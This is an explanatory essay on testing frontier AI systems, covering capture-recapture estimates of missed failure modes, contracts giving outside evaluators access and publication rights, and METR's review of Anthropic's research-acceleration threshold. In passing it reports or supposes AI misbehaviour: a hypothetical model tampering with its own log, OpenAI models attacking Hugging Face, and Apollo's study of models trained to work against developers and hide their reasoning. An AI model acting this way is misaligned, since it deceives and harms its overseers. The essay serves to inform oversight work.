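Two teams can also use capture-recapture, which requires no planted failures, to estimate how many failures they both missed. Biologists use this method to count animals. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later check how many animals in a second catch have marks. If most do, the population is probably small.

Suppose two teams search Aldane's transcripts separately for failure modes, the different ways in which the model goes wrong. Team A finds 20, team B finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. Team B therefore found half of the modes that team A found. If it was equally good at finding the modes that team A missed, it found half of all the modes. With *N* as the total:

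15 ÷ *N* = 10 ÷ 20

*N* = 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

Together the teams found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different modes, so about 5 remain unseen.

Software engineers have used this method since 1992 to estimate how many faults remain in a program after people have inspected it, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) cites a review in which inspections found an average of only 57% of the defects in code and design documents. Engineers can use the estimate of remaining faults to decide whether to inspect a document again.

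El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated inspections by two people and compared six versions of the method. The best was a formula by Chapman that corrects for small samples:

*N* = (20 + 1) × (15 + 1) ÷ (10 + 1) − 1 = 29.5

The correction hardly changes the answer for Aldane, but the standard error is about 3.4, so the number of unseen failure modes could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 11.

In the simulations, Chapman's formula led to better decisions than the usual practice of never inspecting a document twice. Real inspections are a harder test, and Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) noted that few studies had compared the predicted number of remaining defects with the actual number.

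The formula works for teams of unequal skill, but it assumes that team B is no more likely to find a failure mode that team A found than one that team A missed. Teams with the same training or the same search tool tend to find the same easy failures and miss the same hard ones. Their lists then overlap heavily, which makes it look as if little is left to find.

Suppose there are 20 easy failure modes and 40 hard ones, and each team finds 80% of the easy modes and 10% of the hard ones. Each team then finds about 20 modes, 16 easy and 4 hard. About 13 are on both lists, almost all of them easy. The estimate is 20 × 20 ÷ 13, or about 31, but the true total is 60. If neither team could find any of the hard modes, the estimate would be about 20, however many hard ones there were.

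An equation from El-Emam and Laitenberger shows how the error grows. In the first example, team A alone found 10 modes, team B alone found 5, and both found another 10. Therefore:

Unseen failure modes = α × 10 × 5 ÷ 10

If the teams' findings are independent, α is 1 and the teams have missed 5 modes. If shared blind spots raise α to 3, they have missed 15. They can't calculate α from their lists, because they would need to know how many modes they had missed.

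Choosing teams that work in different ways helps, but it can cause the opposite error. If one team looks only for faults in the code and the other only for misleading messages, few of their findings will match and the estimate will be too high. It will also be too high if the teams describe the same failure in different words and count it twice.

A developer may care less about how many failure modes remain than about how soon a customer will encounter one, because a few common failures could cause more trouble than a hundred very rare ones. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability that the next session will reveal a new kind of failure in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. They build on the Good-Turing estimator, a 1953 formula that uses the number of kinds seen exactly once. If 12 failure modes each appeared once in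 Aldane's 1,000 runs, the chance of a new one in the next run would be about 12 in 1,000, or 1.2%.

Ordinary versions of this method assume that evaluators choose the number of runs in advance. A developer who checks the estimate after every run and stops when it looks low enough may be stopping when the estimate is low by chance. Li and colleagues calculate an upper limit that remains valid however often the developer checks. On records of real coding sessions, their limit was lower, and so more informative, than simple limits based on the Good-Turing estimator.

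The basic method assumes that the test tasks resemble customers' tasks and that the grader recognises every failure. Li and colleagues also give versions for tests with a different mix of tasks and for imperfect AI graders, whose grades evaluators correct using a smaller set of accurate ones. These versions still need a reliable judge of what counts as a failure. If everyone at Aldane considers a log in an unread file acceptable, such runs will never be counted as failures, however many runs the company adds.

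## Who may publish: agreements between AI companies and outside evaluators

An outside evaluator can use most of these methods only if the developer hands over models and records and lets its staff talk. In return, the developer usually wants some say over what the evaluator publishes. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised that outside evaluators would control their own findings, and they spent the autumn negotiating what that meant in practice. The evaluators had already written their own standard.

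### What AEF-1 asks for

The AI Evaluator Forum is an industry group for organisations that test AI systems. Its standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. The organisations that wrote these rules must also follow them. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, belongs to the forum and helped develop the standard. The forum's chair, Conrad Stosz, is head of governance at Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

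SecureBio explains in its published principles how it applies AEF-1. It asks the developer for a model as close as possible to the one customers will get, and also for one without safety filters or safety training. The second version shows what the model could do for someone who had got around the safeguards. SecureBio reports which versions it had and for how long. If its access was too limited to assess something, it reports that too, along with the likely effect on its judgement of the risk.

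SecureBio also discloses whether the developer paid for the work. Developers sometimes pay to cover costs, but SecureBio refuses any payment that depends on the results. It chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions. The developer sees the report before publication and can point out confidential business information. SecureBio will remove protected intellectual property and anything that could help someone make a biological weapon, but it does not let developers remove a result because it is unfavourable. If it redacts something, it says whether the redaction materially affects the conclusions, as Charnock and colleagues also recommend.

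These rules bind the evaluator but can't make a developer provide a better version of the model or more time with it. An evaluator given poor access can only tell readers about it or turn down the job.

### What a few days of access can show

SecureBio's report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shows why the dates matter. SecureBio had access to two unreleased versions of the model from April 2 to April 9, 2026, which included six weekdays. OpenAI had switched off the filter that blocks biological content. The model beat every human expert's score on SecureBio's question sets. It also did well on tasks it carried out as an agent, but SecureBio called those results less conclusive.

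A short test can still establish that a model has a dangerous ability, because further testing won't change the fact that the model answered the questions correctly. A null result from a short test is less conclusive, because evaluators who find nothing in a week may have run out of time.

Suppose an evaluator believes it needs 20 working days to examine Aldane's model. Aldane agrees to five and then delivers the model a day late, which leaves four. Suppose too that 20 days would give the evaluator a 90% chance of finding a serious flaw if there is one, and that each day is equally productive. The chance of missing the flaw in *d* days is then:

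P(miss) = 0.1^(*d* ÷ 20)

Like the earlier calculations, the table starts from a 20% probability that the model has a serious flaw. It also assumes no false alarms. In the last column, the evaluator spends the first two days getting its software to work with the model.

| Working days with the model | Chance of finding a flaw if there is one | Probability of a flaw after finding nothing | The same, if set-up takes two days |
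|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 44% | 12% | 15% |
| 4 | 37% | 14% | 16% |

A reader should think a flaw is about six times as likely after four days without a finding as after 20. If set-up takes two days, the late delivery does more harm than it seems to, because it leaves the evaluator two days for testing instead of three and lowers its chance of finding the flaw from 32% to 23%.

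Evaluators probably try their best ideas first, so the early days may be more useful than this calculation assumes. But a short window is likely to limit agentic tests most, because they can't be shortened as easily. A team can run a set of questions in an afternoon, while teaching a model to use laboratory software and then repeating long tasks takes much longer.

If a report gives the dates of the evaluator's access, readers can decide how much to discount a null result. Giving both the agreed and the actual access time is better, because readers can then tell whether the evaluator accepted too little time or the developer provided less than it promised. Readers can make neither judgment from a system card that states only that outside experts found no serious risk.

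### From promises to contracts

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. He said they should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same day to do the same. Days later OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence" and control their findings, and that companies should be able to protect sensitive information.

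The AI Evaluator Forum replied on September 18 with an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It asked that evaluators have full editorial control and access equivalent to that of a company's highly privileged employees. Companies could redact a report to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety, but only through a time-limited process. The letter also asked that evaluators be able to speak directly to the company's board and be protected from retaliatory lawsuits and from losing their funding over unwelcome conclusions. The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of several organisations that would benefit from more evaluation work.

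At the end of the month, leading AI companies signed a one-page White House accord that included a promise to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The accord did not say how the reviews should work.

On October 13, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as recently as October 5, according to two people familiar with the private talks. The companies worried that people working inside one company could carry its secrets to another. One of the two sources said Anthropic's position in some of its talks appeared to have shifted by October 8. The shift came before the article, although Anthropic may already have known that Reuters was asking questions.

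Reuters had also seen a contract between an AI company and an evaluator, and reported that wording in some existing contracts can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. It did not present the contract as one of the new agreements for embedded evaluators. Such a clause is narrower than a right to approve a whole report, and how much it restricts an evaluator depends on what counts as confidential. If everything the evaluator learns on the premises is confidential, the company can block almost any finding.

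Anthropic replied that the description was not accurate for all of its discussions. It said it had made clear in current talks with evaluators it had worked with before that they controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

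Neither reply contradicts the October 5 account. Anthropic objected to a description of "all" its discussions and then described its current ones, and a company can control much of a report without approving its full text. But the account comes from two people Reuters did not name, and a company's opening demands in a negotiation are weaker evidence of its intentions than the terms it signs.

### The terms compared

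Anthropic announced its terms on October 15. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers, with higher tiers giving evaluators more information and more freedom to publish. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier, and six of its staff are working at Anthropic. OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on November 16. Zvi Mowshowitz collected OpenAI's and the evaluators' statements about the agreements on his blog, thezvi. A dash in the table means neither account gives that term.

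| Agreement | Access | Grounds for redaction | Can the company stop publication? | What the evaluator may say about redactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | Enough for a narrow investigation | — | Yes, the evaluator needs approval to publish | — |
| Anthropic, second tier | More information than in the first tier | Similar to the third tier | No | It may challenge them publicly |
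| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Narrow categories set in advance | No | It may describe them and say whether they were justified, without revealing what they hid |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | It can hold back what employees said, unless Apollo can establish it independently | It may explain how they affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |
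| OpenAI and Goodfire | The internal workings of models | — | — | — |
| OpenAI and METR | Samples of models, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | — | — | — |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Selected models, OpenAI's own alignment tests and their results, safety documents and researchers | — | It can for results about models that OpenAI uses only internally | — |

METR's terms at Anthropic come closest to what the forum's letter asked for. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's employees may share information with the METR team much as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. METR can assess the company's incidents and safety practices as well as its models. METR's right to criticise redactions is also a useful check, because a company that cites trade secrecy to hide an embarrassing passage risks having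 METR say so.

This right has limits, though. METR can say that a redaction was unjustified, but it can't show readers why, so the public has to decide whom to believe. Excluding model architecture could also matter, because a change in how a model works internally can affect how easily people can monitor it. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks to the other companies that evaluators work for. Anthropic says it generally tries to share such details, after an internal check, when they are important to an assessment.

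SecureBio has much weaker terms. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and it can publish only with Anthropic's approval. SecureBio's principles deny developers the authority to redact unfavourable findings, but Anthropic could still block those findings by refusing to let SecureBio publish its report. Anthropic has said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review. SecureBio therefore has a chance to earn Anthropic's trust, but also a reason not to annoy the company in the meantime.

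Anthropic did announce this review while it was under way, so readers will know to ask why if no report appears.

OpenAI's agreements cover narrower questions. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. The team will assess whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether demanding tests bring out this behaviour, whether it has occurred in internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports that include the questions it could not assess. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. Transluce has about six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

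Goodfire has a different kind of arrangement with OpenAI. Its researchers specialise in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, and will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's own staff, although Goodfire will also publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It could still make OpenAI's models safer, but hiring a specialist to help fix a product is not the same as submitting to an independent review.

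### What employees tell an evaluator

Under its agreement, Apollo may publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

There is a reasonable argument for this rule. Employees can be mistaken, have outdated information or repeat gossip, and an evaluator who prints their remarks as fact may mislead readers. The company is also answerable for a formal statement that later proves false.

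But the rule is most restrictive when an employee's memory is the only evidence. Suppose the Aldane engineer who saw the log stop during some unrecorded tasks tells an embedded evaluator about it, and no document can confirm her account. The evaluator could run the same tasks and show that the model tampers with its log, but it could show that Aldane already knew only if Aldane agreed to attest to it. Aldane's prior knowledge may be the more important finding for a regulator or a customer.

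How much readers learn from the refusal then depends on how precisely the evaluator may describe it. They learn a good deal from "Aldane would not attest to a statement about earlier tests of the log" but almost nothing from "Aldane declined one request for attestation", since a company could refuse because the statement was false, secret or damaging.

The process may also discourage people from speaking, because an evaluator asking for an attestation has to tell the company what it has heard, and managers may be able to guess who said it. Reuters reports that, the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. Such interviews protect employees much less if the evaluator has to report the useful parts to their employer.

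### Evaluators' ties to the companies

An evaluator with broad rights to publish may still hold back negative findings if it depends on the company. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, list several ways an evaluator can become dependent. Many evaluators are small and could come to rely on one company's contracts. Some of their experts may come from AI companies and still own shares that they cannot yet sell. Others may hope to work for the companies they assess. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud.

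In September, Anthropic named Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. The forum's letter says that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the company they are embedded in. This test has to cover Accenture too, since a critical report could cost it more in other work with Anthropic than Faculty earns from the evaluation. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence and transparency were critical because evaluators were only useful if people could trust them. He is right, but his comment leaves out how much other business Accenture has at stake.

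*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), a critique of AEF-1, is mainly about evaluators' personal ties. The standard's checklist asks whether any of the evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor. Staff can therefore truthfully answer no even if they left the developer last month, just finished consulting for it, or have a job offer from it. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

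Bak-Coleman gives three examples:

- One of METR's evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job while METR was assessing the company, and METR's checklist still said "No" to simultaneous employment.
- A researcher who had left OpenAI for METR worked on a METR report that assessed OpenAI, and the checklist in that report did not mention his former job.
- A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI, and whom OpenAI credited as a contributor to GPT-4o's system card, later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.

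None of this shows that anyone changed a finding. Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own disclosures, so METR did tell readers about them even though the checklist answer was "No". AEF-1 also has a general condition that evaluators disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, and an honest evaluator could reasonably read that as covering a job offer. But readers who look only at the checklist will be wrongly reassured. Asking about the past four years and any current job talks would fix most of the problem with little extra work. Evaluators could still include former employees, who often know best where a company's records are and which questions to ask.

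Goodfire has ties to both companies. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, and OpenAI chose it as an evaluator the following year. Bak-Coleman points out that AEF-1 forbids control by the developer under evaluation but does not expressly forbid control by a competitor. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose Anthropic's stake if Anthropic still holds it, and there is no public evidence that the investment gave Anthropic any control. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report by The Information that Mowshowitz cites. Goodfire reportedly refused because it thought it could be more valuable if it did not sell. The refusal is some evidence of independence, although Goodfire also knows from the offer what it might be worth to OpenAI later.

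METR's dependence on Anthropic is mostly practical. The company supplies the embedded team's computers, office space and access to models, and could end the arrangement. It also works with other METR researchers on separate projects. Anthropic has partly responded by preventing those researchers from seeing the embedded team's work, as Clubic explains. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but METR still has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Anthropic also says that evaluators must have no stake in the company and must not depend on it financially or operationally. It is hard to see how an evaluator that works on the company's computers could be fully independent of it operationally.

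Rumman Chowdhury told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". The clearest evidence for this comes from METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. They stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But they said that they did not want to deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this concern had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. They had changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, and the list of redactions does not show these changes.

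### Why companies want confidentiality

The companies' fears have some basis. An embedded evaluator may learn how a company trains its models, how much computing power it uses and what it plans to release. These facts would be valuable to a competitor, and evaluators often work for several competitors. Some findings could also help criminals, such as a way around a safeguard that the company hasn't repaired. SecureBio withholds dangerous biological details from its own reports and hides test answers from developers so that they can't train models to pass. The forum's letter accepts intellectual property and security as grounds for redaction, so the dispute is mostly about how broad these categories are and who decides what falls into them.

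Confidentiality can also improve evaluations. Anthropic describes its arrangement as deep access for evaluators in exchange for reasoned public conclusions. Infobae reports that the company compares embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. If every document an evaluator saw might become public, lawyers would want to check each one first, and employees would be more careful about what they wrote down. The public may learn more from a frank evaluator who must keep some secrets than from one who can publish everything but has seen very little.

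The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the leading AI companies, says that outside assessments can confirm a company's claims, make its methods more robust and add expertise it lacks. A company can get all three benefits without publishing anything. Readers outside the company, however, benefit mainly from the first, and only if they can see whether the assessor confirmed the claim.

The comparison with banking is also imperfect, as Anthropic itself says. A bank doesn't choose its examiner and can't dismiss one. A regulator can also act on findings the public never sees, for example by ordering the bank to hold more capital. METR has no such powers. It influences companies mainly by publishing, so a restriction on what it can publish weakens it more than a similar restriction would weaken a bank examiner.

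Some of the measures that the companies discussed to protect their secrets would weaken the evaluations. According to Reuters, one proposal was for employees to observe the embedded teams as they worked. An employee is unlikely to report a problem while a colleague from management listens. Another proposal was to stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would reduce the risk of leaks, but it would also make evaluators more dependent on their host and shrink an already small pool of qualified people. Anthropic's separation of the METR team from its colleagues is a less damaging way to deal with the same risk.

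### What the critics say about OpenAI's terms

An objection to any redaction of trade secrets is that information a company considers crucial intellectual property may also be relevant to a model's risk, as a person with experience of dealing with the companies told Reuters. For example, a training method can be both a commercial advantage and the reason a model learned to deceive. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may remove the evidence for a conclusion while the conclusion stays in. Apollo can tell readers that this has happened, which is much better than saying nothing, but readers then have to take the conclusion on trust.

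The other objections are mostly about scope. Even without a veto over publication, a company can prevent findings on a subject by not letting the evaluator examine it. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was less expansive. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the agreement, called the scope extremely narrow. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, may be broader, but the two sides had not agreed on its scope when OpenAI announced the partnership.

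Mowshowitz welcomes the four projects and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but he argues that the agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge. The projects are short, evaluators cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four is meant to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He hopes the pilots will lead to something closer to the original promise.

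Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, all closely involved with the METR report on the Hugging Face attack, were harsher. They think the new structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside evaluators negotiate for small improvements in access during Balesni's last week there. Balesni asked colleagues why these talks were necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

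The three have reason to resent OpenAI, so their view of its motives should be treated with caution. But their main claim is about the agreements, and the published terms, which anyone can compare with Altman's pledge, support it. They also knew from experience how much an investigation can depend on access that the company did not give at first. METR and Redwood had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. Reuters reports that the investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. A fixed scope and timetable could have ended the investigation before they received those transcripts.

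The dismissals may affect what future evaluators learn. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's ostensible reason was that the three had shared information inappropriately while working with outsiders on safety. He does not claim to know whether the dismissals were justified. Even if they were, employees who are unsure what they may tell Apollo or METR now have a strong reason to say less, and evaluators can't ask for an attestation about something they haven't been told.

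## One body of evidence, two reports: METR's review of Anthropic's 2026 risk report

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic published a report on the dangers of its models. The company said AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. METR had begun examining Anthropic's internal data two days earlier, and on November 5 it published two documents on its findings, a review of one section of Anthropic's report and METR's own estimate of the speed-up. Outsiders can seldom compare a company's account of its work with that of an evaluator who has seen its internal records.

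### The threshold

The dispute is about a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous models. The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes it as the point at which AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough to make two years of progress in one. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then speeds up the next round.) By the time Anthropic reaches that point, it plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. If the company admits to crossing the threshold, readers will therefore ask whether it has taken these precautions.

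METR worries that a company whose AI greatly accelerates its research could suddenly have extreme and risky capabilities. In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's February report and criticised the company for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research long before it could replace researchers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes to the company's policy since February.

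"Two years of progress in one" can describe a speed-up relative to the past or relative to a world without AI. Suppose Aldane improves its models twice as fast as last year because it has hired twice as many researchers. It has made two years of progress in one, but AI didn't cause it. Now suppose AI makes Aldane's researchers twice as fast just as the remaining problems become twice as hard. Progress continues at the old pace, although it would be half as fast without AI. Readers who compare Anthropic's statements with METR's need to know which kind of speed-up each statement describes.

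### The public report and METR's verdict

Anthropic's public report was 186 pages long and covered the period up to July 15. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its products and systems, and that AI had significantly sped up its research. But it did not yet believe that the research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. These statements are consistent with any speed-up from well above 1x to just under 2x.

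METR read this report, a private version of it and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as NDTV reports. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had by July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but disagrees about the threshold: "we think it is plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold".

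These two judgements are consistent, because an early-warning threshold is useful only if a company reaches it before the serious danger begins. "Plausible" is also a modest claim, since METR said only that Anthropic could not reasonably treat the matter as settled, not that the July models had probably crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the investigators as colleagues, went further. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, quotes her as writing that the threshold already seems to have been crossed. Her comment came after METR's investigation, which included models that Anthropic finished after July, so it does not contradict the more cautious verdict on the earlier ones.

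The understatement does not seem to be part of a general habit of hiding bad news. In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) from very low to low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another embarrassing disclosure. Anthropic had run contractors' conversations for eleven months without the filters that should stop a model from helping someone build a biological weapon. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, on his blog thezvi, Mowshowitz was moderately reassured that the company had volunteered so much, provided it was not silently leaving out the worst. METR's review is useful because it tests that condition for one section of the report.

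### How METR measured the speed-up

METR's separate assessment ran from August 12 to October 29. The team received test scores for unreleased models, measures of how efficiently Anthropic trains its models, records of computing power, headcounts, staff surveys, counts of code changes and the company's own analyses. It also interviewed about 15 key employees on topics agreed in advance, with particularly sensitive ones excluded. Two Anthropic researchers met the team frequently, gathered data and commented on the analysis. METR thought these two knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring this kind of acceleration. METR called the access unprecedented, although in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive to share.

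The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. When METR plotted the scores of Anthropic's models over time, the line became about twice as steep around October 2025. A simple way to describe such a bend is:

Score before October 2025 = *S* + *r* × *t*

Score after October 2025 = *S* + *k* × *r* × *t*

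*t* is the number of years from October 2025 (negative for earlier dates), *S* is the score in October 2025, *r* is the yearly gain before then and *k* is the acceleration. If the index rose by 10 points a year before the bend and 19 points a year after it, *k* would be 1.9. METR estimated that *k* was 1.9 for Anthropic, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Overall, METR thinks Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the calculation's confidence interval, which covers only the uncertainty in fitting the scores, because the scores may not measure the right thing. NDTV reports that METR's team disagreed somewhat, although the group as a whole believed that the rate had doubled.

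Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration. In the example, if the normal rate was 12 points a year instead of 10, a gain of 19 points would be an acceleration by a factor of only 1.6. The choice of tasks could also exaggerate the result. Benchmarks mostly contain tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and AI may be improving faster at those than at messier work whose goals are hard to define. A point at the top of the index may also take a different amount of research than a point lower down.

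The result also depends on models that outsiders can't test. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies three of these by the names Anthropic gave METR: Model 2, which finished training in July; Model 3, in August or September; and Model 4, in September or October. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could support a case for a single jump, when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, followed by progress at the usual rate. He thinks that explanation no longer works once the internal models are included.

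### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

A doubling in the rate of progress would cross the threshold only if AI caused it, so METR also had to consider other causes. It was confident that the cause was not faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. Anthropic uses more compute than before, but its use was already growing in earlier years. If compute keeps growing at the same rate, that growth can explain continued progress but not a sudden doubling of its rate.

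METR thinks causes other than Anthropic's use of its own AI played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Rodriguez suggests hiring, new data and a research breakthrough as possible triggers, but says they don't explain why the acceleration has lasted so long. METR's best guess is that about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026 came from Anthropic's use of its own AI, but it stresses that this number is very uncertain.

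Some arithmetic shows how close this is to the threshold. If the total rate is 1.9 times the old one, the acceleration is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. AI alone would then have raised the rate to 1.72 times the old one. But Anthropic's researchers were already using some AI before October 2025. If it made them 10% faster then, the speed-up compared with having no AI at all would be 1.72 × 1.1, or 1.89. (The 10% is invented.)

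| Total acceleration | Part due to AI, compared with the old rate | Speed-up compared with no AI, if AI already added 10% before |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (lower end of METR's interval) | 1.40 | 1.54 |
| 1.9 (central estimate) | 1.72 | 1.89 |
| 2.8 (upper end) | 2.44 | 2.68 |

On METR's central estimate, Anthropic's statement that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research could therefore be true, even in October. If the interval is treated as a rough probability distribution around 1.9, and the 80% as exact, there is about a one-in-five chance that AI's contribution alone exceeded two. With the extra 10%, the chance is almost two in five. These figures describe the year to October and leave out the non-public evidence behind METR's verdict on July, so they can't confirm that verdict. But they show why "plausible" is a sensible word when the evidence falls on both sides of a threshold.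 They also suggest that the dispute is more about what Anthropic should do when it can't rule out a crossing than about whose best estimate is right. If Anthropic waits until a crossing is certain, the threshold won't give much early warning.

### What employees told METR

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures in informal polls on Slack. Those using the most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because employees put little effort into their answers and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

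Even if the employees were right about their own tasks, the company's speed-up would depend on how much of its work those tasks make up. If AI speeds up a share *f* of the work by a factor of 12 and leaves the rest unchanged:

Overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ 12)

For *f* = 55%, the result is 2. For *f* = 80%, it is less than 4, because the slow fifth of the work takes up most of the remaining time. An honest report of a twelvefold gain in writing code is therefore compatible with METR's estimate for the whole company, if researchers still have to wait for experiments and interpret the results.

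Employees also told METR that AI was mostly speeding up research as an assistant rather than by working alone. METR understood that AI could not yet make very important, fully autonomous contributions to the main parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life". These accounts are broadly consistent with Anthropic's own automation index, in which Claude collaborated on far more work than it led. But both depend on Anthropic's records and staff, so neither independently confirms the other.

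### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the public version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

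METR put this information at the top of the assessment, before the results. Further down, a table lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR says the table and comments elsewhere in the text cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Some descriptions are vague because precise ones would have revealed sensitive information.

With this help, readers can work out how much public evidence supports each conclusion. The table below does this for four parts of the assessment, using the accounts of Rodriguez, Mowshowitz and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

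| Part of the assessment | What readers can see | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|
| Progress has roughly doubled | The index result with its interval, and staff estimates | More detailed estimates of the acceleration |
| About 80% of the acceleration is due to AI | METR's finding about computing power and some other evidence | Most of the reasoning |
| No major obstacle is likely to stop further progress in the next 12 months | METR's conclusion and its doubts about it | The analysis of possible obstacles |
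| METR had unusually good access | A summary of the data | The detailed description of the data |

Outsiders can discuss the number in the first conclusion, even if they can't test the unreleased models behind it, but the third conclusion gives them almost nothing to discuss. METR says its understanding of the obstacles changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in its current view. Readers who could see that information might reach a different conclusion, and the question of obstacles matters most for whether the acceleration will continue.

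METR separates transparency about conclusions, where readers learn what the evaluator really concluded, from transparency about evidence, where readers can weigh the evidence themselves, compare it with evidence from elsewhere and come to their own view. METR says its assessment does not achieve transparency about evidence, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal.

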